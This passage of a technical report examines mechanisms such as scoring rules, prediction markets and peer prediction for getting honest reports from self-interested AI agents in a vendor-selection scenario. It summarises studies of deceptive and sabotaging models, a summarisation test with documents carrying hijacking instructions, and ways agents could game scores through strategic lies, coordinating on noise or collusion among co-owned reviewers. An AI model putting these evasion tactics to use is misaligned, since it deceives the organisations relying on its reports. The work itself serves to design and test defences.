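The vendors' agents would have real stakes, whereas most of these debaters argued for a side because a prompt told them to. Assigning sides is fairly realistic for the question "Which vendor should we hire?", since each agent has to defend its own vendor. It is less realistic for questions of fact, because C's agent can choose which figures to falsify and will prefer those where a lie is hard to expose. Experiments that assign false statements in advance measure how well judges handle typical lies, and a vendor's best lie may be much harder to detect.

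The accuracy figures also depend on half the answers being wrong. Suppose the organisation uses a judge that is right 76% of the time about both true and false claims, and one claim in ten is false. Of 1,000 claims, the judge would reject 76 of the 100 false ones and 216 of the 900 true ones, so nearly three quarters of its rejections would be mistakes. The organisation should therefore treat a rejection as a reason to inspect the records, not as a verdict on the vendor.

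In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critics could agree with a good solution, and the judge often did well by following them. A's agent gains whenever C looks bad, so it is more like the trained critic of Kenton and colleagues. That critic was told to confirm correct solutions. It often did so at first but rarely by the end of training, because it was rewarded only for objecting. Telling A's agent to be fair is therefore unlikely to restrain it for long. The organisation can use a neutral model as an additional critic and require A's agent to attach a verified quotation or a specific test to every objection.

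Rules that limit style should carry over well, because they do not depend on the debaters' motives. The organisation can cap the length of each statement, use a program to remove jargon and emphasis, and have the judge hear the two sides in both orders. It can also test the judge in advance on old migrations with known results, to see whether a critic improves the judge's verdicts and whether the judge checks objections before accepting them.

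In all of these experiments, both debaters had the same evidence. In the hidden-story studies, both had read the whole story, so each could point out when the other quoted it out of context. But A's agent has not read C's logs. If C's agent shows four genuine entries about successful migrations, the quotation tool will verify all four, and A's agent cannot point to the failures that C's agent left out. A useful experiment would give each debater only half of the story and measure how accurate the judge remains.

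## Paying for accuracy when the outcome is later known

A debate's verdict may be wrong, but some months after hiring a vendor, the organisation will know whether it had to reverse the migration. If it collected forecasts of this beforehand, it can pay each agent according to how accurate its forecast was. An agent then loses money by exaggerating, even if no opponent or judge can see its records.

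### Proper scoring rules

Let $r$ be the probability an agent states that the migration will succeed, and let $x$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule turns $r$ and $x$ into a payment. If the rule pays $r$ after a success and $1-r$ after a failure, an agent that believes 70% maximizes its expected payment by stating 100%. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) calls a rule proper if no report has a higher expected payment than the agent's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. A flat fee is proper, but it gives the agent no reason to take care.

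The quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, pays $1-(x-r)^2$. If the agent believes the probability is $p$, its expected payment is

$$1-p(1-r)^2-(1-p)r^2=1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2 .$$

The agent controls only the last term, which is zero when $r=p$ and costs it money otherwise. The rule is therefore strictly proper.

The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. It pays the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. The table compares the two rules for vendor C, whose migrations succeed 85% of the time.

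| C's agent states | Quadratic: success / failure | Quadratic: average | Logarithmic: success / failure | Logarithmic: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.978 / 0.278 | 0.873 | −0.16 / −1.90 | −0.42 |
| 99% | 1.000 / 0.020 | 0.853 | −0.01 / −4.61 | −0.70 |
| 100% | 1 / 0 | 0.850 | 0 / minus infinity | minus infinity |

If the event does not happen, a forecast of 100% scores only slightly worse than one of 99% under the quadratic rule, but it incurs an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule. Nobody can pay an infinite penalty, so an organisation using the logarithmic rule would have to limit forecasts to a range such as 1% to 99%.

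Both rules reward honesty only on average. If C's agent states 99% when the true chance of success is 85%, it scores higher than an honest agent whenever the migration succeeds. Over 20 such migrations, the exaggerating agent would have the higher total score about 18% of the time under the quadratic rule.

### Scores that allow comparison

Even a forecaster who reports the true probability $p$ loses $p(1-p)$ on average under the quadratic rule. That is 0.02 for a migration with a 98% chance of success and 0.25 for one with a 50% chance. Agents answering the same question all share this expected loss, so their expected scores differ only because of their errors.

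When agents choose their own questions, their scores also depend on how easy the questions are. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that a forecaster may do better by staying silent, even if it knows the exact probability. An agent with an average loss of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%, because an honest answer would lose more than that on average. A forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen its average whatever the outcome.

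The vendors' agents face the same distortion if each forecasts only its own vendor's work. If they forecast honestly, A's agent would lose 0.02 per migration and C's agent would lose 0.13. The organisation could instead give all three agents the same list of migrations under way elsewhere, and count a missing answer as a forecast of 50%.

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) gave six language models the same 93 programming tasks and asked each model how likely it was to solve each task in one attempt. The models were still predicting different events, because each forecast its own success. The last column therefore compares each model with a forecaster that always states a base rate, and a positive number means the model forecast better.

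| Model | Average stated probability | Tasks solved | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | +0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | +0.018 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | −0.111 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | −0.111 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | −0.195 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | −0.305 |

These models had no reason to mislead anyone, so a poor forecast can mean that an agent doesn't know its own abilities. Telling the models how they had done on other tasks reduced their average loss from 0.184 to 0.169.

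Overconfidence still won work in auctions that Fradkin and Krishnan simulated. Each model's bid covered its computing costs and the risk of a $2 penalty for failure, and the model won if it bid less than a random limit between $0 and $1. Leaving computing costs aside, a model that states a 93% chance of success breaks even at $0.15, and one that states 63% breaks even at $1.16. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although they solved the same share of tasks.

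### When the agent wants a particular answer

A vendor's agent cares about the contract as well as its score. Suppose it gains $k$ for each unit of stated probability. Under the quadratic rule it then maximises

$$1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2+kr,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=p+\frac{k}{2}.$$

If the organisation multiplies the score by $s$, the agent's best report becomes $p+k/(2s)$. With $p=0.70$ and $k=0.2$, the agent states 0.80 when $s=1$ and 0.71 when $s=10$.

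An organisation that knew $k$ could subtract the bias from any report below 100%. At $s=1$, the agents of A (98%) and B (94%) would both state 100%, so the organisation could not tell A from B. At $s=10$, they would state 99% and 95%.

The stakes needed in a real tender may be impossibly high, because a vendor wins either the whole contract or nothing. Suppose the organisation will hire C only if C's agent states at least 94%, and that C would earn €20,000. Stating 94% instead of an honest 85% costs the agent $0.09^2s$ on average, so lying pays unless $s$ is more than about €2.5 million. At that level, an honest C would receive about €1.7 million less after a failure than after a success. Adding or subtracting a fixed fee doesn't change this gap, and C may be unable to pay.

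Higher stakes for accuracy do not deter an agent that can influence how the outcome is recorded. Della Penna shows that they can outweigh the agent's interest in the decision, but that they raise the reward for swaying the evaluator at the same rate.

The proof of honesty assumed that the agent cares only about its average payment. A risk-averse agent shifts its forecast towards 50%, where it receives the same amount whatever happens. If the value it places on money grows with the square root of the amount, an agent that believes 85% does best by stating about 78%. The organisation can avoid this by letting the score set the agent's chance of winning a fixed prize. The agent then either wins the prize or doesn't, so it wants the highest chance of winning.

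Payment dates also affect what an agent reports. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that a proper rule stops being proper if the forecaster values payment more after one outcome than after the other. For example, a failed migration may be obvious within days, while a success takes a year to confirm. If the agent values money a year away at 80% of its face value and believes success is 85% likely, it does best by reporting about 82%. Paying on the same date in either case removes the distortion.

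*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes deducting the agent's outside gain from its payment. Suppose a hosting company forecasts whether the old software will lose support this year, and earns €20,000 if the organisation decides to migrate. The organisation pays the company for accuracy but deducts €20,000 if it migrates. The company then gains nothing by pushing for the migration, and doesn't need to know in advance which forecast would trigger the decision.

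The organisation has to know what the company stands to gain. If the organisation's estimates of this gain can be off by up to $\delta$, the company can gain up to $2\delta$ by misreporting, or $\delta$ if the organisation always uses, say, the lowest plausible figure. The incentive to misreport is strongest when the organisation is almost indifferent between its options, so a wrong decision does it little harm. The company might also refuse to forecast and hope that the organisation migrates anyway. To prevent this, the organisation may have to offer as much as the company could gain from the decision.

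Boutilier assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the organisation decides. That is true for software support but not for choosing a vendor, because the organisation will never see how the vendors it rejected would have performed.

### Forecasts about options nobody tries

Even an adviser with no interest in any vendor can have a reason to lie if only the hired vendor's outcome is observed. Suppose vendor A has a 50% chance of finishing on time, vendor C has a 25% chance, and the organisation hires whichever has the better forecast. If the adviser reports both chances honestly, the organisation hires A and the adviser's expected quadratic score is 0.75. If the adviser instead states 20% for A, the organisation hires C and never gets to test the false forecast. The adviser's honest forecast for C then scores 0.81 on average, because C's result is easier to predict.

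*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) takes this example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honesty from a single forecaster if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing at random. The organisation hires vendor $a$ with probability $R(a)$, which can be much higher for the vendor that looks best, and divides the adviser's score for that vendor by $R(a)$. The expected payment is

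$$\sum_a R(a)\,\frac{S_a}{R(a)}=\sum_a S_a ,$$

where $S_a$ is the expected score of the forecast for vendor $a$. The adviser is paid on average as if the organisation had tried every vendor, and gains nothing by steering the choice.

The drawback is that every vendor, including the worst, must have some chance of being hired. If the organisation pays each vendor its own cost, hiring C costs €90,000 more on average than hiring A, so a 5% chance of hiring C adds €4,500 to the average cost of a tender. When C is hired, the score for C's forecast must also be multiplied by twenty, which makes the adviser's income erratic. If the organisation needs only a recommendation, it can avoid randomising by paying the adviser a share of what the choice turns out to be worth, but it must then be able to put a value on every result.

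Hudson's remedy is to hire two or more advisers and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. An adviser that steers the organisation towards a predictable vendor raises everyone's score equally, so it gains nothing. For each vendor, the organisation acts on the most favourable forecast it receives. If both advisers state 20% for A, either can switch to 50%, get A hired and outscore the other by 0.09 on average. If one states 90% for C, the other can state the true 25% and expect to outscore it by 0.42.

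In every equilibrium of this scheme, the organisation hires the best vendor and all forecasts about that vendor are honest. Hudson proves that any rule that achieves this while treating all agents and outcomes alike must be zero-sum. However, the proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Two copies of one model may come close to meeting this assumption, but A's agent and C's agent do not. Equally informed forecasters also earn nothing on average, so the organisation would have to pay them a fixed fee as well. The scheme removes the incentive to mislead that the score itself creates, but A's agent would still have an incentive to help A win.

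Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained only for accuracy learned to steer the choice, so their forecasts for the chosen action improved while forecasts across all actions got worse. Zero-sum training prevented the steering and reversed it in networks that had already learned it.

An accurate forecast can still mislead if it uses the wrong categories. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software. The company values the four possible results at 10, 9, 5 and 0.

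| Result | Value | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software has an expected value of 7.6 and the new one 7.45. But if the forecast combines the two kinds of failure and the company assumes that each is equally likely, the new software appears better, at 7.8 against 7.1. Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can reliably get a single agent to choose the simplest adequate categories, but that it is possible with two agents. The first proposes categories and the second may split them further. If a split changes the decision, the second agent receives a reward taken from the first. This scheme, like the 2024 one, relies on both agents having the same beliefs.

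### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the event it describes. If an agent announces that B will probably fail, the organisation's staff may stop cooperating with B and so cause the failure. A proper score can reward the agent for this, because near-certain outcomes are easier to predict. Under a squared-error penalty, an honest forecaster's average penalty is 0.25 when the chance of failure is 50%, but only 0.09 when it is 90%.

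The organisation can keep the forecast secret until the migration is over, but then it can't use the forecast. Or it can ask for a separate forecast for each possible response, such as "if you assign two more engineers" and "if you change nothing". Hudson points out that this removes the effect, because the forecast influences the outcome only through the response. But the organisation will see the result of only one response, so it again needs random choice or joint scoring.

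### Market scoring rules

Robin Hanson designed market scoring rules to combine many agents' knowledge in one shared forecast. Any trader may change the forecast. When the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of its new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. The trader can't affect the replaced forecast's score, so a strictly proper rule rewards it for entering its true belief.

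Suppose the organisation has hired B and opens a market with the chance of success set at 50%. It pays each agent €1,000 times the change that agent makes to the logarithmic score. B's agent raises the forecast to 90%. The hosting company's agent, which has heard that B's lead engineer is leaving, lowers it to 80%.

| Revision | If the migration succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| B's agent: 50% to 90% | +€588 | −€1,609 |
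| Hosting company's agent: 90% to 80% | −€118 | +€693 |
| Total paid by the organisation | €470 | −€916 |

If the hosting company's agent really believes the probability is 80%, it expects to gain about €44. Every revision has a known author and a measurable value. The intermediate scores cancel, so the organisation pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last, at most €693 here.

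The same rule can run as a market in shares that each pay €1 if a given outcome occurs. If traders hold $q_1$ shares in success and $q_2$ in failure, they have paid in total, apart from a constant,

$$C(q_1,q_2)=b\,\ln\!\left(e^{q_1/b}+e^{q_2/b}\right),$$

where $b$ is €1,000 in the example. B's agent would buy about 2,197 shares in success for €1,609, which moves the price from €0.50 to €0.90. After a success the shares pay €2,197, a profit of €588. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, extend this design to reward traders for evidence as well.

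An agent does best on any single trade, considered alone, by forecasting honestly. But Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that can trade again may enter a false forecast, wait for others to follow it, and then profit by correcting it.

A market that guides a decision also has the problem that forecasts about rejected options are never tested. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in whichever of solar and wind energy is more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If it reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because it didn't change the wind forecast. If it corrects the solar forecast but also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for the solar correction.

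### Language models as traders

A market works best if traders can infer what others know from price changes. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this in 4,076 markets, each with three language models that held different private clues. In the easiest version, each model saw one of three clues, and the answer was "yes" if at least two clues were "yes". A first trader that sees "yes" should move the price to 0.75. A second trader that also sees "yes" can work out the first clue from that price and move it to 1.

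In the main tests, the typical market gave the correct answer a probability of almost 1 in the two easier versions and 0.73 in a harder one. In the hardest version, where each model saw two clues and had to reason about what others could rule out, the probability was 0.5, no better than chance. Stronger models from spring 2026 did better on all but the hardest version, where they were less often confidently wrong but usually stayed near 0.5. Letting the traders post comments made no detectable difference to accuracy.

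Adding copies of one model to a prediction market does little to improve its accuracy. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reported that trading raised accuracy by up to 10% compared with a single answer. But *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group, found no benefit when the traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the formula given earlier for panels of judges, the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using 40 copies didn't help, but mixing different models raised the figure to about 2.2. The researchers traced much of the correlation to training on human preferences, which pushes copies of a model to favour the same answers.

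Markets lost less accuracy than debate as the number of saboteurs grew. Begin and colleagues told some agents to bet against the truth and compared the market with debate without an outside judge. With one saboteur among ten agents, debate was right 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%. With nine saboteurs, debate fell to 44.0%, while the market fell only to 59.6%, partly because overturning a confident price is expensive.

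Unlike these saboteurs, a vendor might have something to gain outside the market. In a €1,000 market like the one above, C's agent could raise its forecast from 85% to 94% at an average cost of €52, and win a contract worth €20,000 to C. Other traders would profit from correcting the price, but only if they knew C's record and had time to act. An organisation that chooses a vendor with such a market should therefore not let a vendor's agent trade last.

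## Scoring claims against other agents' reports

A scoring rule needs an outcome that settles the claim, and many claims never have one. Suppose the organisation wants to know whether each vendor's past migration plans were sound. A bad plan can succeed by luck, so the result of the migration doesn't settle the question. The organisation could hire agents from several consultancies to review the plans. Each reviewer reads the files on a batch of past migrations and reports "sound" or "flawed" for each plan. Under peer prediction, the organisation pays each reviewer according to how its reports relate to the other reviewers' reports.

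### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule pays two reviewers €1 each whenever they give the same answer about the same plan. If both always answer "sound", they can collect every time without opening a file.

The rule can also make an honest reviewer lie about rare, serious flaws, which are the ones the organisation most needs to hear about. Suppose two reviewers both find a plan sound 80% of the time, both find it flawed 4% of the time, and each is the only one to find a flaw 8% of the time. A reviewer that finds a flaw knows there is a two in three chance that the other found none, so it earns more on average by reporting that the plan is sound.

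### Paying for prediction

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed paying reviewers according to how well their reports predict another reviewer's report. The organisation's software turns each answer into a forecast of what a randomly chosen peer will say, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, an answer of "flawed" becomes a forecast that the peer has a 33% chance of saying "flawed", and "sound" becomes a forecast of 9%. A reviewer that found a flaw also believes the chance is 33%. Under the quadratic rule, its expected score is 0.78 if it reports the flaw and 0.72 if it hides it, even though the peer will probably say "sound".

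The software can make this conversion only if the organisation knows the probabilities in advance. Honesty is also not the best-paid equilibrium. If both reviewers always say "sound", each earns 0.99 per plan, while honest work earns an average of 0.90. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proved that this problem is unavoidable when two agents answer a single yes-or-no question and report nothing else, according to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016).

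*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to manage without knowing the probabilities: asking the agents about them, or giving the agents many similar tasks. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks. Each reviewer gives its answer and also predicts what share of reviewers will give each answer. Answer $k$ then earns

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k},$$

where $\bar x_k$ is the share of reviewers who gave it and $\bar y_k$ is the (geometric) average of the predicted shares. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions. If 30% say "flawed" and the average prediction was 20%, "flawed" earns 0.41. If 70% say "sound" and the average prediction was 80%, "sound" earns −0.13.

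The serum works because a reviewer that finds a flaw treats its finding as evidence that others will find one too, so it expects more "flawed" reports than the average reviewer predicts. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that Prelec's guarantee requires an unlimited number of respondents. Later versions work with as few as three respondents.

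### Agreement beyond chance

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh took the other route in 2013, using many similar tasks. Their method for two reviewers has three steps:

1. The organisation gives the reviewers overlapping batches of plans in random order.
2. After they have reported, it picks at random one plan that both reviewed, and one further plan from each batch.
3. Each reviewer gains €1 if they agree about the shared plan, and loses €1 if the first reviewer's answer about its further plan matches the second reviewer's answer about a different plan.

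Reviewers that give every plan the same verdict agree as often on different plans as on the same plan, so they earn nothing. In the table's example, from Shnayder and colleagues, both reviewers find a plan sound 40% of the time, both find it flawed 30% of the time, and they disagree the remaining 30% of the time.

| What the reviewers do | Agree about the same plan | Agree about different plans | Average payment |
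|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 70% | 50.5% | €0.195 |
| Both always say "sound" | 100% | 100% | €0 |
| Both toss a coin | 50% | 50% | €0 |
| One is honest, one always says "sound" | 55% | 55% | €0 |
| Both report the opposite of what they find | 70% | 50.5% | €0.195 |

Rewarding plain agreement would produce the scores in the second column, where answering "sound" every time scores higher than answering honestly. Reversing every answer scores the same as honesty here, but the reviewers would have to coordinate to do it and would gain nothing.

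With more than two possible answers, this rule can break down. If reviewers grade plans from 1 to 5, one reviewer's 1 often goes with the other's 2, and they could both earn more by reporting 1 for either grade. Shnayder and colleagues therefore introduced the correlated-agreement rule, which counts two answers as a match whenever they occur together more often than chance would produce. For findings $i$ and $j$, let

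$$\Delta_{ij}=P(i,j)-P(i)\,P(j).$$

Answers $i$ and $j$ count as matching if $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive. The average payment is then the sum of $\Delta_{ij}$ over all pairs of findings that lead to matching reports. When reviewers are honest, the sum includes every positive entry and no negative one, so no other strategy can earn more. When a reviewer always gives the same answer, the sum is made up of whole columns of the table, each of which adds up to zero, so the average payment is zero.

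Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other on 104 questions. The simpler rule's condition for honesty held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more than three.

The organisation needs to know only which answers tend to occur together, as Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) note in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*. With enough plans, it can estimate this from the reports themselves, using half of the plans to decide which answers count as matching in the other half.

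The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What it provides | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' findings are related | Honest work earns more than zero | The question is purely a matter of taste |
| The plans are similar | Agreement about different plans is a fair measure of chance | One batch contains mostly difficult migrations |
| Reviewers don't know which plans affect their pay | They can't be careful only where it pays | The order of the files gives it away |
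| They have no other information in common | Agreement must come from the finding the organisation wants | They share a bias or agree on a code |
| They care only about the payment | The best-paid report is the one they prefer to make | A vendor owns one of the reviewers |

The first assumption is easy to violate by accident. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on economic research with AI agents, describes how one agent-based method attempted a peer-prediction scheme for honest grading, which the method's own internal reviewer rejected. The paper explains that if the statistic used for scoring is unrelated to what an agent knows, the agent earns at least as much by always giving the same report as by reporting honestly.

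The last assumption rules out using a vendor's agent to review that vendor. A reviewer that reverses a random tenth of its answers loses only a fifth of its payment, or €200 if honest work earns €1,000. But a few false answers about C's plans might win C a contract worth €20,000 to it.

### Scoring sources for a summary

Web pages that want a search engine's AI summary to repeat their message are in a similar position to the reviewers, except that their reward is being included. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, designed Truthful Text Summarization for this case. It scores each source as follows:

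1. A language model drafts an answer from all the *other* sources and splits it into single claims.
2. The model records whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
3. The source scores the rate at which it agrees with the others about the same claim, minus the rate at which it agrees with them about different claims.

The system then drops every source that scores below a threshold and writes the final answer from the rest. The first step leaves out the source being scored, so that source cannot choose the claims that determine its score. In the tender, C's agent could not fill the list with claims about intact records.

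Let $\pi$ be the share of claims that are true and $\alpha_i$ the share that source $i$ addresses. Let $\eta_i$ be its chance of supporting a true claim minus its chance of supporting a false one. Its expected score is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\alpha_i\,\eta_i\,\Gamma_i ,$$

where $\Gamma_i$ is the average of $\alpha_j\eta_j$ over the other sources. (This is the simplest case, in which $\Gamma_i$ is the same for every claim.) A source that contradicts everything has $\eta_i=0$ and scores zero on average. An honest source scores well only if $\Gamma_i$ is positive, so the other sources must be informative on average.

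Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 300 questions from each of two datasets. Each question came with four truthful documents and two that promoted the same wrong answer. One of those two also contained instructions meant to hijack the summarising model.

| Method | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Correct answers, ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise everything | 22.7% | 3.3% |
| Ask the model to keep majority claims | 24.3% | 6.3% |
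| Keep only claims that most sources support | 34.0% | 14.0% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 70.7% | 74.3% |

In another test, four sources that contradicted every claim outnumbered two truthful ones. With majority scoring, the four ranked highest and 18.7% of answers were correct. Truthful Text Summarization gave the four scores of almost zero, and 75.3% of answers were correct.

These tests favoured the method in one respect, because the truthful documents were all rewrites of the same reference passage. Independently written pages would agree less closely. The proofs also assume that sources don't copy each other, so Jiang and colleagues recommend removing near-duplicates first. The shortest truthful document had an average score of 0.04 on one dataset and 0.05 on the other, below the threshold of 0.06, probably because it addressed fewer claims. An honest vendor that writes briefly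 could also fall below the threshold and be excluded.

### Peer Elicitation Games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had one language model answer questions while three others labelled each answer right or wrong. The payment compares two labellers at a time. It divides the tasks into two halves and counts, for each half, how often both said "right" ($a$), how often both said "wrong" ($d$), and how often they disagreed in each direction ($b$ and $c$). The determinant of these counts is

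$$\det\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}=ad-bc ,$$

and the payment is the product of the two halves' determinants. For example, suppose that two labellers agree on all four tasks in one half, with two "right" and two "wrong". In the other half they agree on two "right" and one "wrong" and disagree once. The determinants are 4 and 2, so the payment is 8. A labeller that always says "right" makes both $c$ and $d$ zero, and earns nothing.

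With at least four similar tasks and labellers whose errors are independent, honesty has the highest expected payment whatever the other labellers do. After each round, the labellers shift towards the labels that earned more. Chen and colleagues prove that the labellers' behaviour, not just its average over time, converges to honest reporting. But their analysis keeps the models close to a truthful starting point, so the result gives no assurance that dishonest labellers would become honest. If every labeller always said "right", for example, none could earn anything by changing alone.

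The experiments used three models with about 7 billion parameters as labellers. Their majority vote was right on 70.7% of questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. The models' individual accuracy rose from 42.4%, 46.2% and 62.7% to between 68% and 69%. On the much harder GPQA questions, the vote was right on only 22.5%, compared with 18.1% for the best alternative method. Both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. None of the models had an incentive to mislead, so the results concern accuracy more than honesty.

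### Scoring free text with a weak model

Reviewers' explanations can be more useful than their labels, but a table of counts cannot score them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score whole answers with a small language model that they call the expert. The expert estimates how likely agent $t$'s answer is, then reads agent $s$'s answer and estimates again. Agent $s$ earns

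$$\ln\Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln\Pr(A_t).$$

If reading $A_s$ raises the estimate from 10% to 30%, the agent's score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The expert doesn't need to know the right answer. If all agents share the same beliefs about how their answers relate, it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher score. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately optimal when the pool of agents is large and varied.

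To test the score as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from a conventional judge with 7 billion parameters restored less of it.

Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to tell honest models from deceptive ones. Conventional judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap exceeded 100 times. They suggest that a weaker expert has to rely more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer makes its forecast worse and lowers the score of the model that wrote the answer by more. The pattern also appeared with a model whose deception came from ordinary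 training on human feedback.

The detailed results are less consistent. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. A conventional judge of that larger size reached 0.24. The honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of expert and agent. Average scores correlated well with accuracy in mathematics, hardly at all in the humanities, and negatively in general knowledge. The organisation would therefore have to try several experts on questions with known answers and keep the one that works best.

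### When reviewers make the same mistake

Peer prediction rewards whatever the reviewers have in common, including their errors. Suppose half of all plans are sound, two reviewers built on similar models misjudge the same 20% of plans, and a third judges every plan correctly. Under the rule in the first table, each of the two similar reviewers earns €0.50 when compared with the other and €0.30 when compared with the third, an average of €0.40. The third reviewer earns €0.30, although it is always right. It would earn more by repeating the others' mistakes if it could predict them.

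Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

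Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

Gao and colleagues point out that agents can also coordinate on anything they all see, even if it is pure noise. Two reviewers could say "sound" whenever the customer's name has an even number of letters. If half the names do, the reviewers always agree about the same plan and agree about different plans half the time. They then earn €0.50 without reading the file, compared with €0.195 for honest work in the first table. Gao and colleagues prove that no peer-prediction method that works without knowing the agents' probabilities can rule this out in general. The guarantees that honesty pays best, including the one by Qiu and colleagues, assume that each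 agent has only one piece of information about each task. Copies of one model may coordinate without arranging a code, since they may all react in the same way to a file's length or tone.

Using models from different companies seems the obvious remedy, but it may help little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, they both accept a share of

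$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

When simple classifiers read the judgements of 15 models from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Improving accuracy can reduce shared errors more than adding variety does. By the formula, if each reviewer accepts 25% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared errors from 13% to 11%. Halving each reviewer's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces them to 5.5%.

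Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that needs no answer key. The organisation could ask each reviewer separately whether "The plan includes a way to undo the migration" is true and whether "The plan includes no way to undo the migration" is true. If two reviewers accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the case. It misses shared errors when both reviewers consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

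### Several reviewers with one owner

Deliberate collusion has the same effect as a shared error. Suppose five reviewers can all judge plans perfectly, half the plans are sound, and C secretly controls three of the reviewers. If C's three always report the opposite of what they find, they earn nothing on average, but the two honest reviewers each lose €0.25 per plan. If C controlled only two, the honest reviewers would break even and C's would each lose €0.25.

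Qiu and colleagues found a similar tipping point in a pool of four models. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones once they made up at least half the pool. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when two of the four models were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

Hiding the task assignment makes collusion harder. If the organisation shuffles the files and decides only after the reviews which plans count for payment, reviewers can't coordinate their reports by a file's position or be honest only about the plans that count. But agents with the same owner can still match files by comparing their contents, and reviewers can coordinate through a code based on the customer's name, whatever order the files are in.

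The organisation can also count each responsible party once, however many agents it runs. In the example with three reviewers under C's control, the honest reviewers would then break even and C's would lose €0.50 per plan. This requires the organisation to know who owns each reviewer, but C could hide its control behind separate consultancies.

### Occasional checks against the truth

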